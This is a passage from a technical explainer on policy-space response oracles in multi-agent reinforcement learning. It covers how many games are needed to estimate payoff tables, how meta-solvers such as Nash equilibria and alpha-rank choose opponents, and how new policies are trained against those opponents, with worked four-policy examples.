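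In a symmetric zero-sum game, the last step adds nothing to the limit, because any mixture scores exactly zero against itself in both the true and the estimated table. The limit therefore falls to $\varepsilon$. The four-policy example comes close to this limit. C's true payoff against A is +0.2, so a table that shows A narrowly ahead of C is wrong by slightly more than 0.2. A player who trusts that table and always plays A loses 0.2 on average to C.

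The guarantee covers only switches to policies already in the table. A perfectly accurate table can still have an equilibrium that loses badly to a policy nobody has trained yet.

### How many games are enough

Every entry has to be accurate at once, and a large table gives chance many opportunities. Among 1,225 entries, about 60 should fall outside their own 95% confidence intervals. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of games that is always sufficient. For a table of $m$ win rates to be within $\varepsilon$ everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, each pair needs

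$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With an error limit of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the six pairs in the four-policy table need about 1,100 games each. The 1,225 pairs in a population of 50 need about 2,160 each, or 2.6 million in total. The number of games per pair depends much more on the required accuracy than on the size of the table. With a limit of one point, each pair in the population of 50 would need about 54,000 games.

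Real tables often fall well short of this. For one trio of AlphaGo versions, Tuyls and colleagues had 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairs. They could guarantee with 78% probability that every win rate was within 15 points, which only limits the gain from deviating to 30 points. They also examined a table that PSRO had produced for Leduc poker, a miniature six-card game, using 100 samples per entry. Possible outcomes ran from −13 to +13, so a similar calculation bounds the error at about 4.7 with 95% confidence, while the payoffs in the table ranged only from −6.10 to +1.06.

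These guarantees cover the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. In a simple auction game with 20 samples per entry, Wellman and colleagues calculated an error bound of about 5.6, but the true gain from deviating from the estimated equilibrium was 0.01.

They also describe a more practical check called bootstrapping. The analyst builds a new table of the same size by drawing at random from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, then calculates how much a player could gain in it by deviating from the original equilibrium. Doing this 50 times in the auction game gave an average gain of 0.24, with 95% of the values at or below 0.72. This estimate is still pessimistic, but far more informative than the worst-case limit. The method needs enough recorded games, because a pair that has met only a few times may have produced no unusual results to draw from.

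### Playing fewer games

Some of the noise comes from luck that the system can observe, such as the cards a player receives. The control variates technique estimates how much this luck usually affects the result and subtracts that effect. Wellman and colleagues describe its use in a simulated market for computer parts, where each sample took seven hours of processor time and customer demand varied widely. Correcting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

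The system can save more by playing fewer games between pairs that hardly affect the equilibrium. Suppose only five of the 50 policies appear in it. Checking the equilibrium requires the ten pairings among those five and the 225 pairings between them and the other 45. The remaining 990 pairings, about four-fifths of the table, are irrelevant to the check, but nobody knows in advance which five policies will appear in the equilibrium.

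One solution is to sample in rounds. The system plays some games for every entry, then stops sampling entries whose estimates are already accurate enough or that almost certainly don't belong to an equilibrium. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, found that this can give the same guarantees with far fewer samples. But the system must still play enough games to rule an entry out before it can skip the rest.

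Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, worked with budgets too small for sampling in rounds to eliminate even one entry. Their method simulates some entries and predicts the rest:

1. A group of small neural networks learns from every result so far and predicts the missing payoffs. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
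2. The system solves many plausible versions of the completed table to see which policies tend to appear in the equilibrium.
3. It usually simulates the missing entry with the highest combination of equilibrium weight and uncertainty, but sometimes picks one at random.

The random choices are necessary because the networks can fail to distinguish between two policies that get very different results. Lanier and colleagues proved a tighter version of the limit on errors, which weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses that entry. In three artificial games, it was four to six times tighter than the standard limit. In two simulators of network defence, the method found the least exploitable equilibria at the smallest budgets. Its advantage depends on having results from earlier rounds to learn from. With a fixed set of policies and a small budget, an older search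 method did better.

Another option is to update the estimates after every game instead of completing the table before solving it. *Nash Thompson sampling*, the method analysed in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026), keeps a range of plausible values for each entry. The algorithm first plays every pair once. In each later round, it draws one plausible table, finds an equilibrium of it, plays a pair drawn from that equilibrium, and updates the pair's entry with the result. A pair with few games has a wide range of plausible values, so some of the drawn tables will have equilibria that select it again.

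The parallel version of PSRO that Lanctot and colleagues tested on laser tag adjusts the probability of choosing each policy directly from game results as they arrive, so it doesn't store a payoff table. Its storage grows with the square of the number of players, while a full table grows exponentially. Fictitious play is even simpler because it chooses opponents uniformly, which Bighashdel and colleagues note requires no payoff table.

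### Dropping the scoring games

Liu and colleagues propose eliminating the scoring games. Their method builds what they call a "sketchy" payoff table from the results of the games it already plays to train each new policy. The new policy's average result against each opponent during training goes in its row, and the same numbers with the signs reversed go in its column.

The method also limits how many policies it keeps, and a limit of 30 worked well in the games tested. When the population is full, the method uses the rough table to sort the policies into groups by removing one equilibrium after another, as Czarnecki and colleagues did for the spinning top. It then discards the policy with the smallest weight in the last group. This protects a policy that has a poor average but beats a strong opponent, as C does in the four-policy example.

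| Game | Running time of PSRO compared with the new method |
|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2.58 times as long |
| Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with two players | 1.81 times as long |
| Goofspiel with three players | 6.23 times as long |

In both two-player games, the new method also reached lower exploitability than the other methods tested, though only slightly lower than the best of them in Leduc poker. With three players, calculating exploitability took too much computation, so the comparison used skill ratings from games among the finished agents. Those ratings are weaker evidence of robustness.

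The method gives up an accurate table. A policy improves during training, so its recorded average includes games from when it was still a beginner. More games of the same kind don't remove this bias as they would sampling error, and the usual limit on errors is of little help when the size of the bias is unknown. A rough table may be enough to decide which policy to discard, but standard PSRO also uses the table to choose its final strategy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is difficult without accurate payoffs. One remedy would be to score the surviving policies against one another once, with new games at the end of training. In a symmetric two-player game, 30 policies make 435 pairs, so 100 games per pair would take 43,500 games.

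## Turning the table into a choice of opponent

The meta-solver uses the completed payoff table, which records who beats whom, to assign a probability to each saved policy. The system then uses these probabilities to draw one frozen opponent per episode for the next policy to train against, so a policy with a probability of 1/6 plays about 1,667 of every 10,000 matches. When the two sides have different roles, each side gets its own set of probabilities. A new attacker, for example, trains against defenders drawn using the defenders' probabilities.

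### Solving for a Nash equilibrium

For a two-player zero-sum table, the meta-solver can find an exact equilibrium with a linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software solves it quickly. Write $M_{ij}$ for the payoff of policy $i$ against policy $j$, and $x_i$ for the probability of choosing policy $i$. The program is

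$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & v \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i M_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every saved policy } j, \\
& \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires the mixture to score at least $v$ against every saved policy. Maximizing $v$ gives the mixture with the best worst-case score. Checking the saved policies one at a time is enough, because the score against a mixture of them is an average of the scores against each.

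The four-policy example from the previous section has these payoffs, each equal to twice the win rate minus one:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |

With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four probabilities, the constraints are

$$
\begin{aligned}
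\text{against A:}\quad & -0.6b + 0.2c - 0.5d \ge v \\
\text{against B:}\quad & \phantom{-}0.6a - 0.4c - 0.5d \ge v \\
\text{against C:}\quad & -0.2a + 0.4b + 0.2d \ge v \\
\text{against D:}\quad & \phantom{-}0.5a + 0.5b - 0.2c \ge v
\end{aligned}
$$

The game is symmetric, so the best possible $v$ is zero. Suppose D gets no weight and the mixture ties with A, B and C. The first line then gives $c = 3b$ and the third gives $a = 2b$. Since the probabilities add up to one, $b$ is 1/6, and the mixture is A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 and D 0.

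To check that this is an equilibrium, calculate what each policy would score against it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0 \\
\text{B:}\quad & -\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) = 0 \\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) - \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4) = 0 \\
\text{D:}\quad & -\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = -0.15
\end{aligned}
$$

A, B and C all break even against the mixture, so they meet the indifference conditions and a player has no reason to prefer one to another. D loses against it. Since no switch brings a gain, the mixture is an equilibrium.

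C has the second-worst average win rate in the table, yet it is the most frequent opponent. It is the only policy that beats A, and only by a small margin. A gains 0.6 against B and loses 0.2 against C, so it breaks even only if it meets C three times as often as B. In general, each policy in a three-way cycle like this one gets a weight proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so its average win rate is a poor guide to its weight.

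D gets no weight even though it beats C 60% of the time. Choosing B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time does better than D against all four policies, including C. This makes D strictly dominated, and an equilibrium never uses a strictly dominated policy. The next policy therefore gets no practice against D, and nobody will notice any weakness against D's style until the two meet in the next round of scoring.

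### Other rules for the same table

A meta-solver can be any rule that produces a set of probabilities. Four meta-solvers give the following weights, assuming the policies joined the population in alphabetical order. The last column shows the highest score any saved policy would get against each mixture.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Best score by a saved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 (A or B) |
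| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.225 (A) |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (A, B or C) |
| Alpha-rank | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.19 (A) |

**Training against only the latest policy** requires no table. It differs slightly from self-play because the opponent stays frozen while the learner trains. Here the learner would spend the whole round training against D, the policy with the worst average.

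Zhong and colleagues mention a common variant that keeps the best policy so far and replaces it whenever a new one beats it. In this example, the variant also ends with D. B fails to beat A, C then replaces A, and D replaces C. Although each replacement won its match, the rule has exchanged the policy with the best average for the one with the worst.

**Uniform** weights, as in fictitious play, also don't depend on the results. Adding four copies of C would raise its share of the matches from 25% to 62.5%, whereas in a Nash equilibrium C and its copies would split C's original 50%.

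**Projected replicator dynamics**, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, starts from a model of evolution in which successful types become more common. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixtures, the probability of the first player's policy $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(My)_k - x^{T}My\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the policy's payoff against the other player's mixture, minus the average payoff of the first player's mixture. If the weights in the example start out uniform, A's weight grows fastest and D's shrinks fastest. As A becomes common, C's weight begins to grow because C beats A.

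Left alone, this process can drive a policy's probability close to zero. The method therefore adds a floor. After each small step, it moves the mixture to the nearest one that satisfies

$$x_k \ge \frac{\gamma}{K+1}$$

where $K+1$ is the number of saved policies and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With four policies and $\gamma = 0.2$, each would play at least 5% of the matches, including D. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the uniform mixture.

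Lanctot and colleagues added the floor because they wanted policies that work well in any context. They argue that a policy trained only against an equilibrium can't learn to handle situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. The floor provides some practice in those situations, but it also means that some training matches are against weak opponents.

**Rectified Nash**, proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, trains a successor to each policy in the equilibrium. The successor practises only against equilibrium policies that the original policy beats or ties, so A's successor would practise against A and B but not C.

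**Alpha-rank** follows a random walk over the policies in the table. Each step picks another policy at random and moves to it if it beats the current one, with a very small chance of moving to it if it loses. Each policy's probability is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. Apart from the rare moves to losing policies, the walk can leave A only for C but can reach A from both B and D, so A gets the largest share. In this form, alpha-rank depends only on which policy wins, not by how much, so D keeps 10% of the weight despite being dominated.

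**The strongest current opponent** rule matches each learner with its hardest opponent in a group that is still learning, as in the method of Zhong and colleagues described earlier. In the example, A would face C, B would face A, C would face B, and D would face A or B. One set of probabilities can't describe this rule because the opponent depends on the learner. *Prioritised fictitious self-play*, which DeepMind used in StarCraft II, is a softer version that chooses difficult opponents more often.

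Zhong and colleagues compared their rule with playing the latest agent, the best past agent and a random past agent. In grid soccer, the board game Gomoku and simulated robot sumo wrestling, their rule produced higher-rated agents for the same number of matches per agent. But it trains a whole group of agents, and in the sumo experiment, training four pairs took 10.8 hours, compared with about 2.4 hours for each of the other methods. Comparing results by matches per agent is therefore fair if several good agents are needed, but favors the method if only one is.

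### Ranking opponents by a single number

Some training systems skip the table and give each opponent a difficulty score. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, did this for simulated battles between teams of two aircraft. The difficulty $D_j$ of opponent $j$ is its win rate against one fixed, rule-based policy. The system keeps a target difficulty $\mu$ and chooses opponents with probability

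$$p(j) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(D_j-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how far from the target the choice can stray. Whenever the learner wins more than half of its test matches against the rule-based policy, the target rises by 0.01, up to a limit of 0.8. The pool holds at most 50 opponents, and when it overflows, the system first removes those whose difficulty is furthest from the learner's.

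With 50 opponents, this requires only 50 pairings instead of the 1,225 in a full table. It also avoids wasting time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong. But a single number per opponent can't represent a cycle. If D were the fixed policy in the four-policy example, A and B would both have a difficulty of 0.75, although A beats B 80% of the time. C would have a difficulty of 0.40, although it beats A. With a target of 0.75 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the system would choose A about 450 times as often as C, even though C plays half the matches in the Nash equilibrium.

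The resulting agent did well in 1,000 test battles against each of several agents trained with other learning algorithms. Those agents had trained against opponents from the same curriculum, so the test is weak evidence about the method of choosing opponents. A version trained without the curriculum also reached a high win rate in training, which Li, Liu and Gao attribute mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. Nobody compared choosing opponents by difficulty score with choosing them by Nash equilibrium or uniform sampling.

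### Is a Nash equilibrium the right choice?

The last column of the table of weights contains the best argument for Nash. Against the uniform mixture, a learner could score +0.225 by reproducing A, which adds nothing to the population. Lanctot and colleagues similarly criticize fictitious play because it can keep generating the same best responses. Against the Nash mixture, no saved policy or mixture of saved policies scores above zero. A learner that does has therefore found something new, along with a weakness in the table's most robust mixture, which is the kind of weakness most worth fixing. This argument assumes that the table is accurate and that the learner can find the weakness, and the Nash mixture is protected only against policies already in the table.

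The Nash equilibrium can concentrate on very few opponents. If each new policy beats all the earlier ones, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the newest, and the learner is back to training against only the latest policy. A small change in win rates can also shift the weights sharply. As shown earlier, A becomes the only opponent once C wins fewer than half of its matches against A. If C won 51% of them, the equilibrium would instead be about 39% A, 2% B and 59% C.

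Two correct solvers can also return different mixtures for the same table. Zhong and colleagues give the example of matching pennies with a third option for the second player. The second player gets the same guarantee from playing the first two options half the time each, from playing the second option a third of the time and the third option two-thirds of the time, or from any blend of these two mixtures. All of these are equally safe as final strategies, but the choice changes the training opponents, since one solver might leave out the third option and another the first.

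Outside two-player zero-sum games, players who choose from different equilibria can both lose, like the two drivers on the narrow road. Equilibria are also harder to find. The time needed to solve a two-player zero-sum table grows polynomially with its size, but no known algorithm is efficient for all general tables. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, point out that even approximate equilibria are intractable in some two-player games.

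Alpha-rank has been proposed as a replacement for Nash equilibrium because it gives a single answer and is practical to compute with many players. It was competitive with an exact Nash solver in two-player Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and in Leduc poker. In some poker games with three to five players, it converged faster than approximate Nash solvers.

Replacing the solver without changing the training goal can stop the loop from finding a policy that beats all the others. Muller and colleagues construct a five-policy game in which one policy, X, beats each of the others by a tiny margin, while those four beat one another by large margins. Alpha-rank gives X all the weight once X is in the population. But a learner that maximises its average payoff chooses a large win over one opponent over a tiny win against all of them. Starting from one of the other four policies, the loop adds the remaining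 three and then stops without adding X, because its next best response is a policy it already has.

They solve this by rewarding the learner for the share of opponents it beats, weighted by alpha-rank, instead of its average payoff. X then gets the highest possible score and joins the population. The example shows that the meta-solver and the training goal must suit each other. With Nash weights in a two-player zero-sum game, the ordinary average payoff is the right goal.

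### The most useful opponent to learn from

The equilibrium identifies the opponents that matter most, but a beginner may learn little from them. *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti, 2024) reports an example in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both get the same payoff if their choices match, but a player who defects against a cooperator gains at the other's expense. In the paper's version, a match lasts many rounds, for example 200, and the learner is told only whether it won, drew or lost on total payoff.

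The learner could practise against any of five fixed strategies. *Defector* always defects, and *Tit-for-Tat* cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. The other three were a strategy that always cooperates, one that changes its move after a bad result, and a more complex zero-determinant strategy. Defector is the equilibrium strategy because no opponent can finish ahead of it.

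The researchers trained learners on every ordered selection of these opponents and split 100,000 interactions equally among the opponents in each selection. They then calculated how much each opponent improved the final result, on average, when it came last. Tit-for-Tat had the highest value, at 0.34, even when the final test was against Defector. Practising against Tit-for-Tat alone was enough to do well against all five.

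The rules of the game may explain this. Against Defector, a learner that cooperates even once falls behind for good. Its best result is a draw, which requires defecting in every round, so a beginner loses almost every match and gets no hint about what to change. Against Tit-for-Tat, the learner moves ahead when it starts defecting and falls back to level when it stops, so it wins whenever its last move is a defection. A beginner choosing at random therefore wins half its matches and draws the rest, and it can learn from the difference.

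Diaz and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to choose opponents by how much the learner improves. Their method for measuring this takes far too much computation for regular use, since it requires training on every ordered selection of opponents. The experiment covers only one small game with five hand-written opponents, but it undermines the assumption that the equilibrium strategy is automatically the best training partner. Nash weights are best justified when training continues until the learner has found something close to a best response, whereas an easier opponent may teach it more when training is limited.

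### Solvers discovered by machines

Since no rule is best in every respect, some researchers have let computers search for one. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (Feng, Slumbers and colleagues, 2021) replaced the meta-solver with a neural network that maps the payoff table to the weights. The network works on tables of any size, and the order in which the policies are listed doesn't affect their weights.

To train the network, the system runs the population loop for several rounds and measures the exploitability of the final mixture. It then adjusts the network to reduce exploitability, tracing the effect of each choice of opponent through all the later policies. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used shortcuts that trace the effect through fewer rounds or estimate it by trying small random changes. The network can adapt to learners that find only approximate best responses,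 a case standard theory tends to ignore. It matched or beat PSRO in several small games, and a network trained on Kuhn poker also outperformed PSRO in the larger game of Leduc poker.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, searched for readable program code rather than a neural network, whose choices come without an explanation. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search began with uniform weights. Each candidate's score was the average exploitability it reached across four small card and dice games.

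The search produced a solver called *SHOR-PSRO*, which combines two methods. The main one, a form of regret matching, keeps a running total of how far each policy's payoff exceeds the average payoff of the saved policies, and chooses policies in proportion to their positive totals. The second method favours the policy currently scoring highest, and its share falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds. A bonus for rarely chosen policies shrinks over the same period.

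After 100 rounds, this solver matched or beat the best standard solvers in 8 of 11 games. Li and colleagues then tested it on random games with three to five players, using 1,000 games of each size and type. The solver consistently reached lower exploitability than uniform weights, alpha-rank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching. They left two-player games out of the random tests because an exact Nash solver would easily have done best.

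When they removed parts of the solver one at a time, most of its complexity turned out to be unnecessary. They used a logarithmic score on which zero means no change and positive values are improvements:

| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | −1.525 |
| Remove the preference for the highest-scoring policy | +0.012 |
| Remove the gradual schedule | +0.013 |
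| Remove the bonus for rarely chosen policies | +0.007 |
| Replace everything with a much simpler solver, PM-PSRO | +0.032 |

*PM-PSRO* keeps the running totals and averages the resulting weights over at least 1,000 internal steps, with no schedule, bonus or second method. The search was therefore useful mainly because people could extract a simple rule from its result. All these experiments used exact payoffs and exact best responses, so they don't show how well either solver works with noisy tables and imperfectly trained networks.

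### Separating training from evaluation

The search could produce two different solvers because the weights have two uses. During training, they determine which opponents the next policy meets, and including weak or unusual ones can make sense. After training, they determine which mixture the finished system plays, and including a weak policy only makes that mixture easier to beat. Uniform weights, for example, may help build a good population even though A scores +0.225 against the uniform mixture in the four-policy example.

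SHOR-PSRO trains with the average of its weights over many internal steps, but its evaluation solver uses only the weights from the last step. Using the evaluation solver for training lowered the score by 0.557, probably in part because the last step can fall in the middle of a cycle, which averaging would smooth out. Using the training solver for evaluation raised the score slightly, by 0.048, and PM-PSRO uses one solver for both. Training and evaluation are still worth distinguishing, but they don't always require different solvers.

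The distinction also matters when researchers compare methods. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) found in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that comparisons can mislead when researchers evaluate each method's population with a different solver. Suppose two methods both produce the population A, B and C from the example, but one is scored by the exploitability of the uniform mixture and the other by that of the Nash mixture. If only these three policies count as possible opponents, the first scores 0.133 and the second scores zero, and the difference comes entirely from the evaluation.

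Wang and colleagues recommend judging each population by the least exploitable mixture it contains, or at least using the same solver for all of them. Li and colleagues treat their two solvers as one package, so their results show that the package works, but not how much of the gain comes from a better population.

Balduzzi and colleagues offer another way to compare populations, called *relative population performance*. Let $M_{PQ}$ be the table of payoffs for every policy in population $P$ against every policy in population $Q$. Each side picks its best mixture, and the measure is the value of the resulting game:

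$$v(P,Q) = \max_{p}\min_{q}\; p^{T} M_{PQ}\, q$$

A positive value means that some mixture of the policies in $P$ beats every mixture of those in $Q$. In the example, a population containing only A scores −0.2 against one containing B and C, because the second population can always play C, which beats A. Adding B to the first population raises the score to +0.2, with A played a third of the time and B the rest. B alone cannot beat its own copy, but this mixture of A and B beats every mixture of B and C. Extra copies of existing policies don't affect the result, and neither does the solver that each population used in training.

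Even so, a population that beats its predecessor is not necessarily more robust. Three populations containing only A, only B and only C, respectively, would beat one another in a cycle, just as the policies do.

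## Training the next policy against the chosen opponents

Once the meta-solver has set the probabilities, the system trains a new policy to beat the mixture of opponents. This step often takes the longest. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed their version of PSRO on Leduc poker. Training took 60% of the running time, filling in the payoff table took 31%, and solving it took less than 1%.

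### One training round

The learner plays one frozen opponent per episode and updates its network from the rewards. The saved policies and their probabilities stay fixed throughout the round, so the learner faces a stationary problem, in which the value of an action in a given situation does not change.

The learner doesn't know which opponent it has drawn, but it can often infer this from the opponent's moves. Suppose policy C in the four-policy example always makes a certain opening move, while A and B each make it half the time. The probability that the opponent is C starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after that opening. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, note that a learner with a complete memory of the match can treat the whole mixture as one opponent whose behaviour depends on the match so far.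 A network that sees only the current position may miss evidence from earlier moves.

Training stops when a budget runs out or the learner passes a threshold. Bighashdel and colleagues allowed 10,000 episodes per response in two poker games and 50,000 in simulations of simple moving agents. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses a threshold. A language model keeps revising a policy written as code until the policy wins more than 60% of its games against the saved policies. A threshold saves time when the opponents are easy, but a policy can pass it on average while losing to one of them. In the four-policy example, policy A averages 65% and still loses to C.

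The system then saves the new policy and extends the payoff table. If the two sides have different roles, each side trains its own response before the meta-solver runs again.

### What a positive score means

As noted earlier, a learner that beats the Nash mixture in a symmetric zero-sum game has found something new. The proof is short. The mixture scores zero against itself, and this zero is a weighted average of the scores of the policies in its support, which are the ones with a positive probability. Write $x_i$ for the probability of policy $i$ and $s_i$ for its score against the mixture:

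$$\sum_i x_i s_i = 0, \qquad s_i \le 0 \text{ for every saved policy } i$$

The second condition holds because no switch is profitable at an equilibrium, so no policy scores above zero against the equilibrium mixture. The weighted average of the scores is zero, so every policy with positive weight must score zero. This is why A, B and C all broke even in the four-policy example, while D, which has no weight, could score below zero.

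If a learner's true score against the mixture is +0.1, it plays differently from every blend of the population, and the mixture's exploitability is at least 0.1. When the two sides have different roles, the learner has to beat the value of the table's equilibrium instead of zero.

The score should come from a large enough set of new matches instead of training results. Over 400 games without draws, the standard error is about 0.05 on the payoff scale, so a measured score of +0.05 could easily be luck.

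### When the response is only approximate

A score of zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that no policy can beat the mixture or that this particular learner got stuck. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) observe in *NeuPL* that in complex games there is no efficient way to tell a temporary plateau from a true best response, so developers tend to cut training short on hand-set schedules. A learner can fall far short of what is possible, as when the network attacker described earlier scored 0.03 with one training reward and 0.66 with another.

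If the stuck policy resembles an existing one, adding it barely changes the equilibrium. The next learner then meets much the same opponents and may get stuck in the same place, which looks like convergence. A sensible way to check for this is to train several new responses from different random starting points with a larger training budget. When Bighashdel and colleagues could not calculate exact responses, they trained three candidates for each agent, with twice the usual number of episodes, and used the best.

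With a fixed number of training episodes, the learner also gets less practice against each opponent as the population grows. In 10,000 episodes, it plays each opponent 2,000 times if there are five equally likely opponents, but only 200 times if there are 50. Liu and colleagues, who removed the scoring games from PSRO, give this as one reason for limiting the population. In Leduc poker, their method did significantly worse without the limit, and also with the limit when policies were discarded at random. A very low limit also hurt performance, probably because the system discarded policies it still needed. Nash weights reduce the problem when the equilibrium uses only a few policies, but an opponent with a weight of 1% still appears in only 100 of the 10,000 episodes.

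Starting each policy from scratch also wastes practice. In a football simulation, every new network would have to learn to move and control the ball before it could learn tactics, while facing opponents that get stronger each round. *NeuPL* argues that this becomes unworkable after a few rounds. Yao and colleagues start each new policy as a copy of the previous one, which preserves the basic skills but may also keep the learner close to an old style of play.

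The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, keeps a running record of earlier adjustments. Liu and colleagues found that clearing this record at the start of each round generally improved results, although most public versions of PSRO carry it over.

### Training several policies at once

Training several levels in parallel, as in the deep cognitive hierarchies described earlier, can shorten the wait. A later method, Efficient PSRO, keeps several unfinished policies in training, each playing against those below it. When the lowest one meets the stopping rule, the system freezes it and starts another. Bighashdel and colleagues note that parallel training needs a lot of hardware and doesn't reduce the number of responses to train. Its effect on playing strength can also be small. In Goofspiel, Yao and colleagues found that agents from the parallel method Pipeline PSRO won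 53% of their games against agents from ordinary PSRO, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

NeuPL (neural population learning) puts the whole population into a single network. Besides its usual observations, the network receives a list of probabilities that describes a mixture of opponents, and it plays the policy trained against that mixture. The first policy is fixed, the second trains against the first, the third trains against the Nash mixture of the first two, and so on. The opponents are copies of the same network given other lists as input.

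All the policies after the first keep training together, so none of them freezes too early, and a skill learned for one is available to the rest. The drawback is that most opponents keep changing during training. But the first policy is fixed, so the second can settle, then the third, and so on. The population grows only as needed, because a new policy gets its own training goal only if the previous one has entered the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the network learned the three hands and then a response to a mixture of them.

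The researchers also tested NeuPL on running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around and have to infer what the opponent is doing. NeuPL found ways to beat strong opponents that comparable methods missed, and was more efficient than PSRO with Nash weights. In simulated football, it learned a short series of best responses without a hand-set stopping rule. The benefit of a shared network depends on how much the policies have in common, and training one policy could interfere with another.

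A successor, Simplex-NeuPL, occasionally trains against a random mixture instead of the one from the meta-solver. According to the self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues, the aim is a network that can respond well to any mixture, including mixtures of weak opponents.

### Sharing experience between players

In standard PSRO, each player trains its response in separate matches, so a round takes 20,000 episodes if two players train for 10,000 each. Bighashdel and colleagues instead play one set of 10,000 episodes between the current mixtures and use the records to train both responses. Over 100 rounds, this reduces the total from 2 million training episodes to 1 million, and the saving grows with the number of players. Sharing episodes doesn't help in a symmetric game with one population, because there is only one response to train.

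The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the records to cover every situation. In Leduc poker, it stalled while ordinary PSRO kept improving. The records contain only what happened when the old policies played. If none of them raises with a jack, for example, the records contain nothing about what follows such a raise, so a learner can't find out whether it is a good move.

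The researchers tried four remedies:

- **Staying close to the old mixture** wherever the records were thin helped a little. It still fell well short of PSRO, even when the researchers chose the best definition of "thin" afresh in every round.
- **Random moves** brought moderate gains. They worked best at a rate of 10%, and above 40% the results were worse than with no random moves at all.
- **Moves from the unfinished response** worked much better. With half the play coming from the policy in training, the method nearly matched PSRO's exploitability with half the training episodes.
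- **Occasional separate training** closed the remaining gap. Going back to separate matches every tenth round brings the total to 1.1 million episodes, still 45% fewer than PSRO.

The third remedy concentrates the records on situations the new policy is likely to reach. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest that it also shows each player how its opponent is about to change, which might explain why it improved faster than PSRO in the early rounds. It also performed about as well as PSRO in three simulations with moving agents, although exploitability there was only estimated.

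The paper also proves that this extra exploration can move the final strategy at most $2R\delta$ further from equilibrium, where $\delta$ is the share of play made up of extra moves and $R$ is the range of payoffs. At the best setting, $\delta = 0.5$, this limit equals the entire range of payoffs, so it is of no use. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, which used three random seeds each.

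### Rewarding policies for being different

Another way to avoid near-copies is to pay the learner for being different from the population. Its goal then becomes

$$\text{payoff against the mixture} + \lambda \times \text{difference from the population}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much difference is worth. A positive total no longer shows that the learner beats the mixture, since it could come entirely from the second term, so the payoff has to be checked separately.

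Much depends on how a method measures the difference between policies. Several earlier methods used payoffs, favouring a policy whose results against the saved opponents were unlike any that the existing policies could produce, even in combination. Yao and colleagues proved that this can favour the wrong policy, judging populations by their population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the saved policies can reach.

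The counterexample gives one player three stronger hands in rock-paper-scissors. Each works like the ordinary hand, except that it beats that hand instead of tying with it. The player already has scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and can add one of two candidates. The opponent's saved policies use only rock and paper.

| Player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
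| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Strong paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Strong scissors does better than ordinary scissors only against scissors, which the opponent hasn't saved yet. Against rock and paper, the two get the same results, so strong scissors earns no reward under a measure based on payoffs. The half-and-half candidate earns the reward because it produces a new pair of results, but it adds nothing useful because it never does better than strong rock. With the original three policies, the player can guarantee an average of 0.2 against any opponent. Adding the half-and-half candidate leaves this at 0.2, while adding strong scissors raises it to 1/3.

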